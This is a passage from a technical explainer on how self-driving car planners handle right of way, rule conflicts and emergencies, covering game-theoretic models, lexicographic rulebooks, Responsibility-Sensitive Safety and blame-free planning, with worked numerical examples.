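Fox and colleagues mention threats other than a crash, such as fines, public embarrassment and small water pistols for use on assertive pedestrians. In the table, a driver who pushes in gets 3, while one who waits for the ego vehicle gets 1, so an expected penalty of more than 2 would make pushing in worse than waiting. Video from the car's cameras might create that expected penalty if drivers believed someone would act on it.

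Torkel Bjørnskau's "zebra crossing game" (2017) uses game theory to explain a real case where road users disregard formal priority. In Norway, cyclists may ride across a zebra crossing but must yield to cars, yet drivers often let them go first. A cyclist who gets off and walks becomes a pedestrian, and drivers must stop for pedestrians. If a driver loses two seconds letting a cyclist ride across but six waiting for the same person to walk, the driver does better to yield at once. The cyclist's threat to get off and walk is credible, legal and harmless, unlike the threat in the game of chicken.

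The Norwegian example suggests that road users can ignore a priority rule in a stable and fairly safe way, as long as they all expect the same behaviour. A driverless car could still get stuck if other drivers exploit it. Suppose another driver pushes in with probability *q* each time the car's turn comes. On average, the car loses *q*/(1 − *q*) turns before it gets across, so the delay is small while few drivers push in but rises steeply once most do. The car loses a quarter of a turn at *q* = 0.2, one turn at 0.5, and nine at 0.9. If each lost turn takes four seconds, the last case adds 36 seconds at every such intersection.

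A car that never gave up its turn would avoid this delay, but it would hit drivers who hadn't seen it, because the threat of a crash deters only people who are paying attention. If a crash scores −1,000, going is better than yielding only when the chance that the other car will fail to stop is below 0.3 percent. That chance is probably much higher when the other car is close to its stop line and still not slowing.

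### Yielding only in an emergency

The ego vehicle could instead keep its turn in ordinary traffic and give it up only in an emergency. Other drivers would then have to create a real danger to gain anything, and few would do that to save four seconds. How well this works depends on when the planner decides an emergency has begun.

Suppose another car approaches its stop line at 12 metres per second and can stop within 14.4 metres by braking hard, at 5 metres per second squared. A planner that yields when a car is three seconds from its line and not braking would yield to this one at 36 metres. The other driver can therefore bluff by holding speed for another 1.8 seconds and still stop if the self-driving car goes anyway. The planner would also yield to many drivers who intended to stop but hadn't yet begun to brake, since a driver who brakes at 3 metres per second squared doesn't need to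 start until 24 metres from the line.

A stricter planner would give up its turn only when the other car could no longer stop at its line. Waiting that long can be safe if the ego vehicle is starting from rest. Suppose it sets off at 2.5 metres per second squared when the other car is 30 metres from its line, and the other car's path is 8 metres ahead of the ego vehicle. After 1.3 seconds, the other car can no longer stop at its line. If the ego vehicle then takes 0.3 seconds to respond and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it stops 4.8 metres from where it started, more than 3 metres short of the other car's path.

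To take this planner's turn, a driver would have to continue past the point where they could still stop at the line. That is much riskier than bluffing, and it means running a stop sign in front of a car with cameras. But the more reliably the ego vehicle stops, the safer this is for a driver who expects it to. Yielding only in emergencies therefore discourages exploitation but doesn't prevent it.

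Liu and colleagues' payoffs provide even less protection, because they treat an approaching car as a danger whether or not its driver is about to stop.

The defence is weakest against pedestrians. A pedestrian can create an emergency by stepping off the kerb, and the car has to stop however often people do this. Some driverless cars may already be more cautious than necessary around pedestrians. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that a driverless car hit nobody in simulated crosswalk encounters, but in 69 percent of cases its behaviour in the later phase was "ultra-conservative", the most cautious of five grades.

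Other drivers may also misread why a car yielded. In one of the simulations by Li and colleagues, a car followed the rules and waited for another that had priority. A third car, which used level-*k* reasoning and ignored right of way, took the wait as evidence of a timid driver and went ahead of the waiting car, even though the waiting car had priority over it. Similarly, if a driverless car gives up its turn in a real emergency, everyone else at the intersection could conclude that it will yield to them too.

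### Switching between caution and assertiveness

Some recent planners estimate what kind of driver they are facing before choosing how assertively to drive. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (Qi, Aori and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that switches between three controllers. The defensive controller plans for the worst the other car could do, the reactive one accounts for the other driver's likely response, and the probing one makes small moves to test whether that driver is cautious or aggressive. A neural network selects the simplest controller predicted to perform nearly as well as the best.

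Probing updates the planner's belief about the other driver. Suppose the planner starts with a 50 percent belief that the driver is cautious and 50 percent that the driver is aggressive. When the ego vehicle speeds up briefly, the planner expects a cautious driver to brake at 1 metre per second squared and an aggressive one to accelerate at the same rate, with a standard deviation of 1. If the other car brakes at that rate, the belief that its driver is cautious rises to 88 percent. A second such response raises it to 98 percent, and the ego vehicle can go ahead with much more confidence.

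The researchers simulated an intersection without signals and a motorway-style ramp, and measured how often the ego vehicle went first.

| Controller | Crossed the intersection first | Merged in front at the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Reactive | 23.9% | 24.6% |
| Probing | 48.5% | 43.0% |
| Switching | 46.2% | 44.8% |

None of the ramp runs ended in a collision. Half of the simulated drivers were cautious and half were aggressive, so a rate of about 45 percent is roughly what a planner would achieve by going ahead of most cautious drivers and yielding to aggressive ones. The switching planner used its defensive controller in 56.3 percent of the steps at the ramp and its probing controller in only 1.4 percent, so a car can apparently be cautious most of the time without always going last.

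The tests were easier for the planner because every simulated driver was one of the two types already in its model. The switching planner was also too slow for real-time use. It took 0.31 seconds on average to compute, compared with 1.15 seconds for probing alone, but each simulated step lasted only 0.05 seconds. It would need faster code or hardware to keep up on a road.

Qi and colleagues' planner takes account of both cars' positions and speeds and its belief about the other driver, but not of which car arrived first. Another leader-follower planner, in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025), gives the right of way to whichever car first reaches a line 6.5 metres from the point where their paths meet. Without such a rule, a cautious driver could speed up briefly when the ego vehicle probed, be mistaken for an aggressive one and go first out of turn.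 Adding the order of arrival would let Qi and colleagues' planner treat that driver as taking the ego vehicle's turn, and yield only if the other car couldn't stop.

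## Ranking the rules instead of weighing them

Most of the planners described so far add up costs or payoffs, and any such sum determines how much gain on other goals can offset a loss of safety. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 25 metres from a fallen load. It can brake gently and hit the load, cross the centre line into an empty oncoming lane, or brake hard and stop 2.5 metres short.

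| Option | Impact speed | Time across the centre line | Braking beyond the comfortable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake gently (3 m/s²) | 8.7 m/s | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 2 s | 0 |
| Brake hard (5 m/s²) | 0 | 0 | 2 m/s² |

If the planner assigns 10 penalty points for each metre per second of impact speed and 50 for each unit in the other two columns, braking gently scores 87 points and the other options score 100 each, so the car brakes gently and hits the load. Raising the collision weight to 100 increases the crash's penalty to 866 points, which fixes this case, but enough minor violations can still outweigh a crash. If avoiding the crash meant breaking 18 minor rules at 50 points each, the total would be 900 points, and the crash would again have the lower penalty.

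Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that weighted sums can also miss sensible compromises. Suppose three plans have penalties of (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6) on two rules. If the two weights add up to 1, the third plan's weighted penalty is always 6, while the lower of the other two is never more than 5, so no choice of weights makes the planner pick the compromise.

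### Comparing collisions first

Lexicographic ordering ranks the criteria instead of trading them off against each other. The planner compares options on the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then their second. Suppose collisions come first, the centre line second and comfort third, and lower scores are better. Braking gently scores [8.7, 0, 0], crossing the line scores [0, 2, 0] and braking hard scores [0, 0, 2]. The planner eliminates braking gently on the first number and crossing the line on the second, so the car brakes hard.

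On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, braking hard would still end in an impact at 5 metres per second. Under the same ranking, the car therefore crosses the line, without a special exception for wet roads. The ranking also works for the truck approaching a car at a red light, provided that the collision score covers crashes from every direction. If the crossing road is empty, pulling away breaks only the red-light rule, while staying put leads to an impact at 15 metres per second.

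Engineers call this approach minimum-violation planning. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) proposes keeping the most important rules and temporarily breaking less important ones, since avoiding a collision matters more than staying in lane. According to the paper, other methods looked for a plan that met the whole specification and reported failure if none existed.

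The rules in that work are formulas in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as **G** ("always") and **F** ("eventually"). **G**(in lane) means that the car never leaves its lane, and **F**(at destination) means that it gets there at some point. A computer can check whether a planned path satisfies each formula, but the result is only true or false. To compare two paths that break a rule, the planner also needs a measure of how badly each one breaks it, such as the time spent in violation. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) extended the approach from a fixed map of discrete states to continuous motion.

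### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed a more flexible kind of ranking for the driverless-car company nuTonomy in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule in a rulebook is a function *r* that gives every possible outcome *x* a score *r*(*x*), which is 0 for full compliance and rises with the severity of the violation. An outcome includes the movements of the self-driving car and everyone else in the scene.

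A rule's score has to guide the car even when the car can't comply with the rule. If a speed-limit rule scores 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, a car that has to speed briefly has no reason to slow down again. Scoring the time spent above the limit gives it a reason. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a crash still brakes as much as possible. Because a rulebook ranks options without removing any, it always leaves the planner something to choose, whereas a set of constraints can rule out every option.

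Rules in a rulebook can be ranked one above the other, share a rank, or have no stated order. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule *r* on which *x* does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule *r*′ on which *x* does better:

*r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*) implies that some *r*′ > *r* has *r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*)

Suppose a rulebook ranks avoiding collisions above both comfort and staying on the right side of the centre line, but doesn't rank those two against each other. In the fallen-load example, crossing the line and braking hard are then both better than braking gently, but neither is better than the other. Developers have to fill such gaps before the car can drive. The car crosses the line if they rank comfort higher and brakes hard if they rank the centre line higher.

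Censi and colleagues proved that developers can add a priority between unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank or add a new rule at the bottom without reversing any of the rulebook's existing strict preferences. A regulator could therefore fix the top of the ranking and leave the rest to manufacturers. Censi and colleagues argue that the priorities for safety and liability should come from public debate, not from engineers. Their production software used about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups.

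One of their experiments shows how much the order matters. The planner received false data showing two vehicles suddenly about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was moving at 9.5 metres per second and couldn't stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit more slowly. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's own fault above those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. It did so because that ranking treats even a gentle collision that is the car's fault as worse than a violent one caused by someone else.

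### Rankings inside a game

A rulebook ranks outcomes for one car, but those outcomes also depend on what other drivers do. *Urban Driving Games with Lexicographic Preferences and Socially Efficient Nash Equilibria* (Zanardi, Mion and colleagues, 2021) models traffic as a game in which every driver puts the shared goal of avoiding collisions first and personal goals second. In the illustrative go/yield game below, each pair gives collisions and then seconds of delay. The ego vehicle's pair comes first, and lower numbers are better.

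| | Other car goes | Other car yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego vehicle goes** | [1, 0], [1, 0] | [0, 0], [0, 3] |
| **Ego vehicle yields** | [0, 3], [0, 0] | [0, 3], [0, 3] |

Zanardi and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, such a game has a potential, a single score for the whole scene that improves whenever one player improves its own result. In the table, the potential ranks outcomes by collisions first and then by total delay. It is [1, 0] if both cars go, [0, 3] if one goes and [0, 6] if neither does. The outcome with the best potential must be a Nash equilibrium, because if a player could do better by changing its own action, the potential would improve too. That equilibrium is also efficient, since it has the shortest total delay possible without a crash.

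A planner can find an efficient equilibrium by solving one joint problem, or it can let each simulated player in turn switch to its best response. With a finite set of actions, the switching must end, because every switch improves the potential.

The table still has two equilibria, but the crossing order can determine which one applies if it ranks below avoiding collisions and above avoiding delay. Suppose the ego vehicle arrived first. Going out of turn is now worse for the other driver than any delay, so that driver yields and the ego vehicle goes. If the other car can no longer stop, only the left column applies and the ego vehicle yields. Unlike in Liu and colleagues' two-car payoffs, the ego vehicle's best action depends on what the other car does. The drawback of a strict ranking is that if the driver who arrived first never moves, the other car waits forever, because no amount of delay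 outweighs the crossing order.

The proof also requires each driver's personal costs in the 2021 game to depend only on that driver's own actions, according to *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026). Time spent waiting at a line can meet that condition, but a private preference for a large gap to the car in front can't. Without such a condition, there may be no stable outcome. For example, if one driver wants to share a lane with a second driver, who wants a lane alone, one of them always has a reason to switch. *Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Lexicographic Preferences* (2017) therefore treats whether a stable outcome exists as a question to decide for each game.

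Even when equilibria exist, drivers may settle on a bad one. *How Bad is Selfish Driving?* (2022) measures this inefficiency with the price of anarchy, which is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost possible. If the worst equilibrium delayed two cars by 6 seconds in total when 3 was possible, the ratio would be 2. The paper proves upper limits on this ratio by treating road space at a given moment as a resource that drivers share. In its simulations, the equilibria were efficient even when the cars had learned their behaviour separately by trial and error. But the limits depend on how drivers trade closeness to other cars against comfort and progress, so they apply when planners add these costs together, not when they rank them strictly.

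*Posetal Games* (Zanardi, Zardini and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to partial rankings like those in rulebooks. It gave two conditions on the players' preferences, either of which guarantees an equilibrium when every player has finitely many actions, and showed how adding priorities reduces the number of equilibria. In its simulated driving game, cars chose from a fixed list of trajectories, and an engineer could explain each result by the rank of the rules the cars broke. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Lee, Peters and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) instead allows each player any number of strictly ordered priority levels.

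Letting each player switch to its best response in turn can be slow. In *Multi-agent motion planning using differential games with lexicographic preferences*, Miller and Mitra point out that finding each best response generally means solving a non-convex optimisation problem, in which a plan can be better than every similar plan without being the best overall. They introduce a type of lexicographic game for which a planner can compute best responses effectively.

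### Merging with rules that depend on the past

Some traffic rules depend on what has already happened. Under the zipper rule, when a lane ends, vehicles in the continuing lane must let vehicles from the ending lane merge alternately, so whether a car may pass depends on who went before it. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Modeling and Testing Multi-Agent Traffic Rules within Interactive Behavior Planning*, built such rules into a planner that treats merging as a dynamic game, in which players act repeatedly as the scene changes.

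The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries sequences of actions, such as braking, changing lane or keeping a gap, simulates how traffic would respond, and spends more time on the sequences that turn out well. Rechecking the whole history at every step would be slow, so the planner translates each temporal-logic rule into a small state machine and stores the machine's current state at each point in the tree. When a car breaks a rule, the machine adds a penalty and resets, so the planner can count repeated violations.

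Esterle and colleagues took starting positions from recordings of real traffic and simulated what followed. The ego vehicle had a target speed of 14 metres per second and the others had one of 10, which created conflicts. They compared versions of the planner that all ranked avoiding collisions first and, below that, included the zipper rule, a safe-distance rule, both or neither.

Almost none of the runs ended in a collision. The versions without the zipper rule broke it in about a quarter of cases, so avoiding crashes doesn't guarantee fair merging. The versions with both rules never broke the zipper rule and kept a safe distance in most cases. Reversing the order of the two rules made little difference, because the car could usually follow both. The experiment therefore shows that including a rule helps, but it barely tests the ranking. Prediction was also easy, because the simulated drivers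 followed the model the planner used to predict them.

### A tiny risk outranks everything

A strict ranking lets even the smallest reduction in risk justify any violation of a lower-ranked rule. In an example from Halder and colleagues, a plan with costs of [3.005, 100] beats one with [3.006, 2] because it is 0.001 lower on the first rule, even though it is 98 higher on the second.

A car stopped at a red light always has some tiny chance of being hit from behind. A planner that ranked collision risk first would run the light if crossing an empty road looked slightly safer, even with no truck in sight. At the all-way stop, the same planner would yield at any negative safety margin. The lower rules matter only when risks are tied, and measured risks are almost never exactly equal, so those rules would hardly ever affect the decision.

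Engineers have three main ways to soften the ranking, and each brings back some of the judgement that it was meant to remove.

**Thresholds** treat every risk below a fixed level as acceptable. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) defines the score for a rule as max(ρ − γ, 0), where ρ is the estimated risk of breaking the rule and γ is the level the designer tolerates. In the paper's example, a car drives at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on a pavement 25 metres ahead. One of them might step into the road, and some are more likely to cross if the car slows down, because they think it is yielding.

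| Plan | Chance of a collision | Lesser violations |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | Slight delay |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | Delay and discomfort |
| Keep speed but move 1 m sideways | 0 | Leaves its lane by 1 m |

If the designer tolerates no risk of collision and no lane departure, the car brakes hard whenever it passes people on a pavement. If the designer tolerates a 0.1 percent chance of a collision, the car keeps going. If the designer tolerates no collision risk but allows the car to leave its lane by a metre, it moves sideways. Slowing gently, which many drivers would consider careful, has the highest chance of a collision, although the impact would be slower. It is the best plan only under certain settings, such as a limit on how severe the worst case may be.

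Setting the threshold means deciding how much danger to accept for convenience. With these illustrative probabilities, a fleet that kept going past 10,000 such groups a day would have about ten collisions a day. A small difference in risk can also change the decision, because the planner ignores a risk just below the threshold but puts one just above it ahead of every lesser rule.

Esterle and colleagues used a threshold for a different reason. Their planner estimates risk from a limited number of simulated futures, and with a strict ranking, a single simulated collision could make it reject an otherwise good plan.

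Tolerances treat similar violations as equal. The obvious method, which ignores small differences between plans, can produce a cycle in which every plan loses to another. Suppose three plans have risks of 1.0, 1.6 and 2.2 and lower-priority costs of 3, 2 and 1, and the planner ignores differences in risk below 1. The second plan then beats the first on lower-priority costs and the third beats the second, but the first beats the third on risk.

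Halder and colleagues avoid this by sorting each violation into fixed levels. Speeding by 0.5 or 1 km/h might count as the same level, and speeding by 10 km/h as a higher one. In their example, a broken-down car blocks the lane, and they rank avoiding collisions first, progress second and staying in lane third. Since there are only two collision levels, seven progress levels and four lane levels, they can represent the whole ranking with a single number, which is 32 times the collision level, plus 4 times the progress level, plus the lane level.

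| Plan | Collision, progress and lane levels | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0, 1, 1 | 5 |
| Pass without returning | 0, 1, 2 | 6 |
| Pass further out without returning | 0, 1, 3 | 7 |
| Stay in lane without hitting the car | 0, 5, 0 | 20 |
| Hit the car | 1, 4, 0 | 48 |

This makes the ranking a weighted sum. The weights work because the points for the lower rules add up to at most 27, which is less than the 32 points for a collision. Halder and colleagues note that with continuous scores, no single number preserves the ranking in general. Ordinary methods then have to solve one problem for each rule in turn, which takes longer.

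Fixed levels discard information, so the planner can choose a plan that is worse on a more important rule. In this example, every collision has the same level, so if every available plan ended in a crash, the planner would choose one that made more progress, even if it hit the other car faster. Adding more collision levels would reduce the problem, but two different crashes could still share a level.

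**Grouped rules** allow trade-offs only between rules of similar importance. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019), a robot may weigh rules of equal priority against each other, but no amount of compliance with lower rules can justify breaking a higher one. If the centre line and comfort shared a group in the fallen-load example, their weights would determine whether the car crossed the line or braked hard, and it would never hit the load to avoid either. Grouping alone doesn't solve the problem of tiny risks, because the collision group would still outrank everything below it, and it brings back exchange rates within each group.

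For driving, grouping the rules and setting a threshold for collision risk seems best. Engineers would still have to choose numbers, but an inspector could find the threshold and see how much collision risk the car accepts before it breaks a lesser rule. In a weighted sum, that amount depends on all the weights.

### Rankings that depend on the situation

A fixed list of priorities may not cover every situation. Censi and colleagues suggest learning less critical rules and priorities from observed driving, which would let a car adapt to local habits while safety rules keep the highest priority. But this may not produce one agreed ranking, as Wongpiromsarn cites preference data showing that people disagree about the best way to drive.

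Lercher and colleagues instead derive each ranking from the law and the scene. They worked with ships, whose collision rules mostly cover two vessels at a time, so a ship may have to hold its course for a vessel overtaking it and, at the same time, turn away from another crossing its path. Regulators would write a general guideline that ranks legal concerns such as collision avoidance, and software would turn it into a game for the vessels present. Operators could add private goals, such as a preference for speed. The researchers proved that these additions can remove equilibria but not create them, so an operator can't use them to introduce an unlawful equilibrium.

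They tested the method on seven encounters with two to four vessels. The vessels settled on plans that broke a rule only when a conflicting rule of higher or unranked priority forced the violation, or when no available manoeuvre could have prevented it. An investigator would want that kind of explanation after a driverless car went out of turn. The method also identified every vessel that departed from the agreed plan in the tests, but at an intersection it would have to do so within a second or two.

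## How a planner recognises an emergency and permits a violation

A planner must detect that a collision is likely before it can use a ranking or a threshold to decide which rule to break. Most of the planners described so far make that judgement implicitly, as part of a payoff or cost function. Some engineers instead write it as an explicit test, called a trigger.

### Three ways to detect danger

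The simplest trigger is time-to-collision, the gap to another road user divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A planner can also compare the braking it would need to stop in time with the braking the tyres can deliver. The most demanding test is to search the available trajectories and declare an emergency only if every lawful one ends in a crash.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 14 metres per second when another car pulls out and stops across its lane, 28 metres ahead. The planner takes 0.2 seconds to respond, during which the vehicle travels 2.8 metres, leaving 25.2 metres for braking. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of 14² / (2 × 25.2), or 3.9 metres per second squared.

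| | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | 2 s | 2 s |
| Braking needed | 3.9 m/s² | 3.9 m/s² |
| Braking available | 7 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |
| Result of braking fully in lane | Stops 11.2 m short | Hits the car at 4.4 m/s |

Time-to-collision is the same on both roads, but the ego vehicle has a reason to cross the centre line only on the wet one. At this speed, it can still stop until the time-to-collision falls to 1.2 seconds on the dry road or 2.2 seconds on the wet one. A fixed trigger of 1.5 seconds would therefore come too late on the wet road, and one of 2.5 seconds would come more than a second before the car had to brake on the dry road. Time-to-collision also misses some dangers. If one car follows another 5 metres behind and both are travelling at 25 metres per second, the gap isn't closing, so the time-to-collision is infinite.

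Checking whether there is a lawful way out comes closest to testing what would justify a violation, but the result depends on which trajectories the planner considers. A planner that considers only going or yielding might find no lawful way out when slowing slightly would have been enough.

A planner that waits until no lawful option remains also has less time to act. Suppose the ego vehicle could avoid the stopped car by moving 2 metres sideways, and its tyres grip as well sideways as they do in braking. Braking stops being enough when the stopped car is 16.8 metres away in the dry or 30.8 metres away in the wet. If we ignore the time needed to straighten up, the ego vehicle has to decide to swerve by the time it is 13.4 metres away in the dry or 17.8 metres away in the wet. Crossing the line is therefore both necessary and still possible for about a quarter of a second on the dry road and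 nine tenths of a second on the wet one.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a trigger based on what another driver might reasonably do next. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It turns the legal idea of reasonable care into distances and required responses. For one car following another, the smallest safe gap is:

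*d*<sub>min</sub> = *v<sub>r</sub>*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v<sub>r</sub>* + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *v<sub>f</sub>*² / 2*B*

Here *v<sub>r</sub>* and *v<sub>f</sub>* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear driver's response time. The formula assumes the worst reasonable case, in which the front car brakes at up to *B* while the rear car accelerates at up to *a* until its driver responds, then brakes at no less than *b*. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

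Suppose both cars are travelling at 14 metres per second, ρ is 0.5 seconds and *a* is 3 metres per second squared. On a dry road, with *b* at 5 and *B* at 7, the safe gap is 17.4 metres. On a wet road, with *b* at 3 and *B* at 3.5, it is 19.4 metres. The gap grows by only 2 metres because the front car also loses grip. If the front car has better tyres and can still brake at 5 on the wet road, the safe gap is 27.8 metres. For a stationary obstacle, it is 31.4 metres in the dry and 47.4 metres in the wet.

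Once the gap is too small, the situation is "dangerous" and the rear car must brake after its response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved by induction that no cars collide if everyone keeps to the model's assumptions and responses. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to check that the model is safe for cars travelling along a lane. The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than *B*. A very high *B* would prevent this, but the rear car would then have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, making normal traffic impossible. The researchers therefore want regulators to choose the parameters.

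### When the other driver doesn't yield

One principle of RSS is that "right of way is given, not taken". If a car is stuck in an intersection after its light has turned red, a driver with a green light and enough room to stop must brake for it. Mobileye's *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* confirms that a driverless car that hit a vehicle blocking the intersection would be at fault under RSS. An editorial by Intel (2019), which owned Mobileye at the time, gives four-way stops as an example of where drivers have to negotiate and should yield if others claim the right of way.

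The duty has a limit. Under RSS, the car isn't responsible for the collision if a pedestrian steps out against a red light when the car is already too close to stop.

Suppose the ego vehicle has priority at the all-way stop and another car approaches at 12 metres per second. If the other driver has a response time of one second, and the car can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared and brake at 5 or more, the situation is dangerous under RSS when the car is within 32.6 metres of the ego vehicle's path. The ego vehicle may still drive normally, since the other driver has a second to start braking. If the driver hasn't started by the end of that second, the car is 20.6 metres, or 1.7 seconds, away, and the ego vehicle must avoid the crash if it can.

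Unlike Liu and colleagues' payoffs, RSS depends on evidence that the other driver has failed to respond. But RSS needs to be given who has priority, so another part of the software would have to record who arrived first.

### Evading one crash without causing another

RSS requires the ego vehicle to take evasive action when another road user has failed to respond properly and a "legal" manoeuvre is available. "Legal" here means meeting the model's own conditions, not traffic law. The manoeuvre must avoid a collision, assuming the other vehicle continues as it is, and end at a safe distance. It must also stay within set limits on acceleration and braking, and its first movement must respect the ego vehicle's duties to everyone else nearby.

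Lane markings aren't part of these conditions, and traffic signals matter only for determining who has priority. So if a truck is about to hit a car waiting at a red light and the crossing road is empty, RSS can require the car to pull away. If a pedestrian is crossing in front, the duty not to hit the pedestrian rules this out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered making it a basic duty to accelerate away from a car approaching from behind, but found that this could conflict with the duty to brake for a car in front. They therefore made evasion an extra duty that applies only when the basic ones allow it.

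The parameters determine whether permission to break the rule comes in time. Suppose the truck is travelling at 15 metres per second, and the planner assumes it may accelerate at 1 metre per second squared during a one-second response time, then brake at 5 metres per second squared or more. The situation becomes dangerous when the truck is 41 metres away. If the truck hasn't responded a second later, it is 26 metres away. A stationary car that accelerates at 3 metres per second squared would need a head start of 37.5 metres to escape, so it can no longer avoid the crash. RSS therefore doesn't require the car to pull away, although doing so would cut the closing speed at impact from 15 to about 8 metres per second.

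The planner acts sooner if it assumes that a truck has weak brakes. If it expects the truck to brake at only 3 metres per second squared, the two distances are 58 and 43 metres. The car can then escape with nearly 6 metres to spare if it reacts at once, but it must keep accelerating or turn out of the truck's path to reach a safe distance.

### Monitors that check the law while driving

RSS tests for danger, so a planner that also has to obey traffic law needs a separate test for violations. *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2023) adds one after the motion planner. The software checks speed and following distance continuously, and other rules only when triggered, for example by a planned lane change. If the predicted path would break a rule, the software substitutes a lawful speed or lane position and adds constraints that keep the car to it.

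Corrections can conflict, so each has a priority score. Distance rules score 4, right of way 3, speed 2 and other restrictions on manoeuvres 1. A rule that applies only during a particular manoeuvre scores about 39 percent lower, because the car can avoid breaking it by abandoning the manoeuvre. The right-of-way rule for changing lanes therefore scores 1.8 and ranks just below the speed limit.

Ma and colleagues tested the framework on recordings of congested Chinese highways, after doubling the speeds and distances to make the traffic less dense. Compliance rose from 13.85 to 84.46 percent. Most of the remaining violations occurred because cars were already breaking a rule when they entered the recording, or because other drivers put them in violation. The journal version of *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving* (2023) adds that traffic efficiency fell by 2.7 percent. None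 of the recorded vehicles had crashed, and the surrounding traffic couldn't react to the changes.

The 2023 framework by Ma and colleagues has no exception for emergencies. They left conflicts between safety and full compliance with traffic rules for future work, and suggested dividing the rules into hard and soft constraints.

*Law compliance decision making for autonomous vehicles on highways* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor that does allow violations. It first removes unsafe and unlawful manoeuvres from a list of candidates and picks the best of the rest. A motion planner then represents nearby vehicles, the road and the traffic laws as "potential fields", which apply a penalty that rises as the car gets closer to a danger or a violation. In four test scenarios, the car obeyed the law when that was safe and broke it temporarily in emergencies.

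Because the fields are part of the planner's cost function, the planner breaks a rule when the safety field becomes steeper than the legal one. The shapes of the fields therefore determine when it breaks a rule, much as the weights do in Shu and colleagues' planner. Four scenarios can show that the method can break a rule for safety, but not how often it would do so unnecessarily.

### A car that can't be blamed

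In *Blame-Free Motion Planning in Hybrid Traffic*, Park, Andert and Shrivastava (2023) aimed for a car that is never to blame for a crash, because no car can avoid every crash that human drivers cause. Their Blame-Free hybrid Traffic (BlaFT) Rules define two zones ahead of each vehicle. The crash envelope covers the distance the vehicle needs to stop with maximum braking, and the response envelope covers the distance it needs with the gentler braking other drivers expect. Both allow for the vehicle accelerating during its response time.

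For a car travelling at 12 metres per second with a response time of 0.1 seconds, the crash envelope is about 12 metres long if the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared. The response envelope, which assumes gentler braking of 2 metres per second squared, is about 38 metres long. The planner looks for another route or speed when another vehicle's worst-case path overlaps the car's response envelope. If two crash envelopes overlap, a crash may be unavoidable.

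The planner tries alternative routes and accelerations, starting with maximum braking, and rejects any that reach the speed limit or corner too hard. If none works, it brakes fully on its current path. It therefore can't exceed the speed limit to escape a crash. It also doesn't respond to a truck approaching from behind in the same lane, because it checks only for vehicles ahead when the car is keeping its lane.

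Park and colleagues proved that no collisions occur if every vehicle follows the rules on a structured road and starts from a safe state. They also proved that a BlaFT car among human drivers is never to blame. Both proofs assume that other vehicles move continuously along the road and that the planner estimates their response times and acceleration safely. At traffic lights, the planner doesn't predict vehicles on conflicting routes. It assumes that other vehicles will obey the signal, which is wrong when a driver runs a red light.

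The proof about blame also uses a narrow definition of blame. Park and colleagues start from two conditions from US tort law, that the car did not cause the crash and was not negligent, but their derivation reduces these to having the right of way. A car that could have moved out of the truck's way but stayed put would count as blameless, although RSS could require it to move.

The researchers simulated 30 vehicles on a loop of road in half-hour runs, with ten runs for each setting. They made the human-driven cars unsafe enough to crash. Collisions fell roughly in proportion as the share of BlaFT cars rose, reaching zero when every car followed the rules. At a speed limit of 25 metres per second, average delay fell by up to 34 percent. This is good evidence that cautious spacing helps in simulated traffic, but no car had to break a traffic rule to avoid a crash.

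### When a game helps in the last seconds

Under RSS and BlaFT, the ego vehicle responds to another driver without solving a game. *Decision Making via Game Theory for Autonomous Vehicles* (Vicini, Albut and colleagues, 2022) analyses an emergency where a game might matter. Two driverless cars are side by side on a two-lane road when a deer appears in front of the left car. Each car can stay in its lane or swerve right, which takes the right-hand car off the road. The paper's example payoffs are −3 for hitting the other car, −2 for hitting the deer, −1 for leaving the road and 0 for driving on. The left car's payoff comes first.

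| | Right car swerves | Right car stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Left car swerves** | 0, −1 | −3, −3 |
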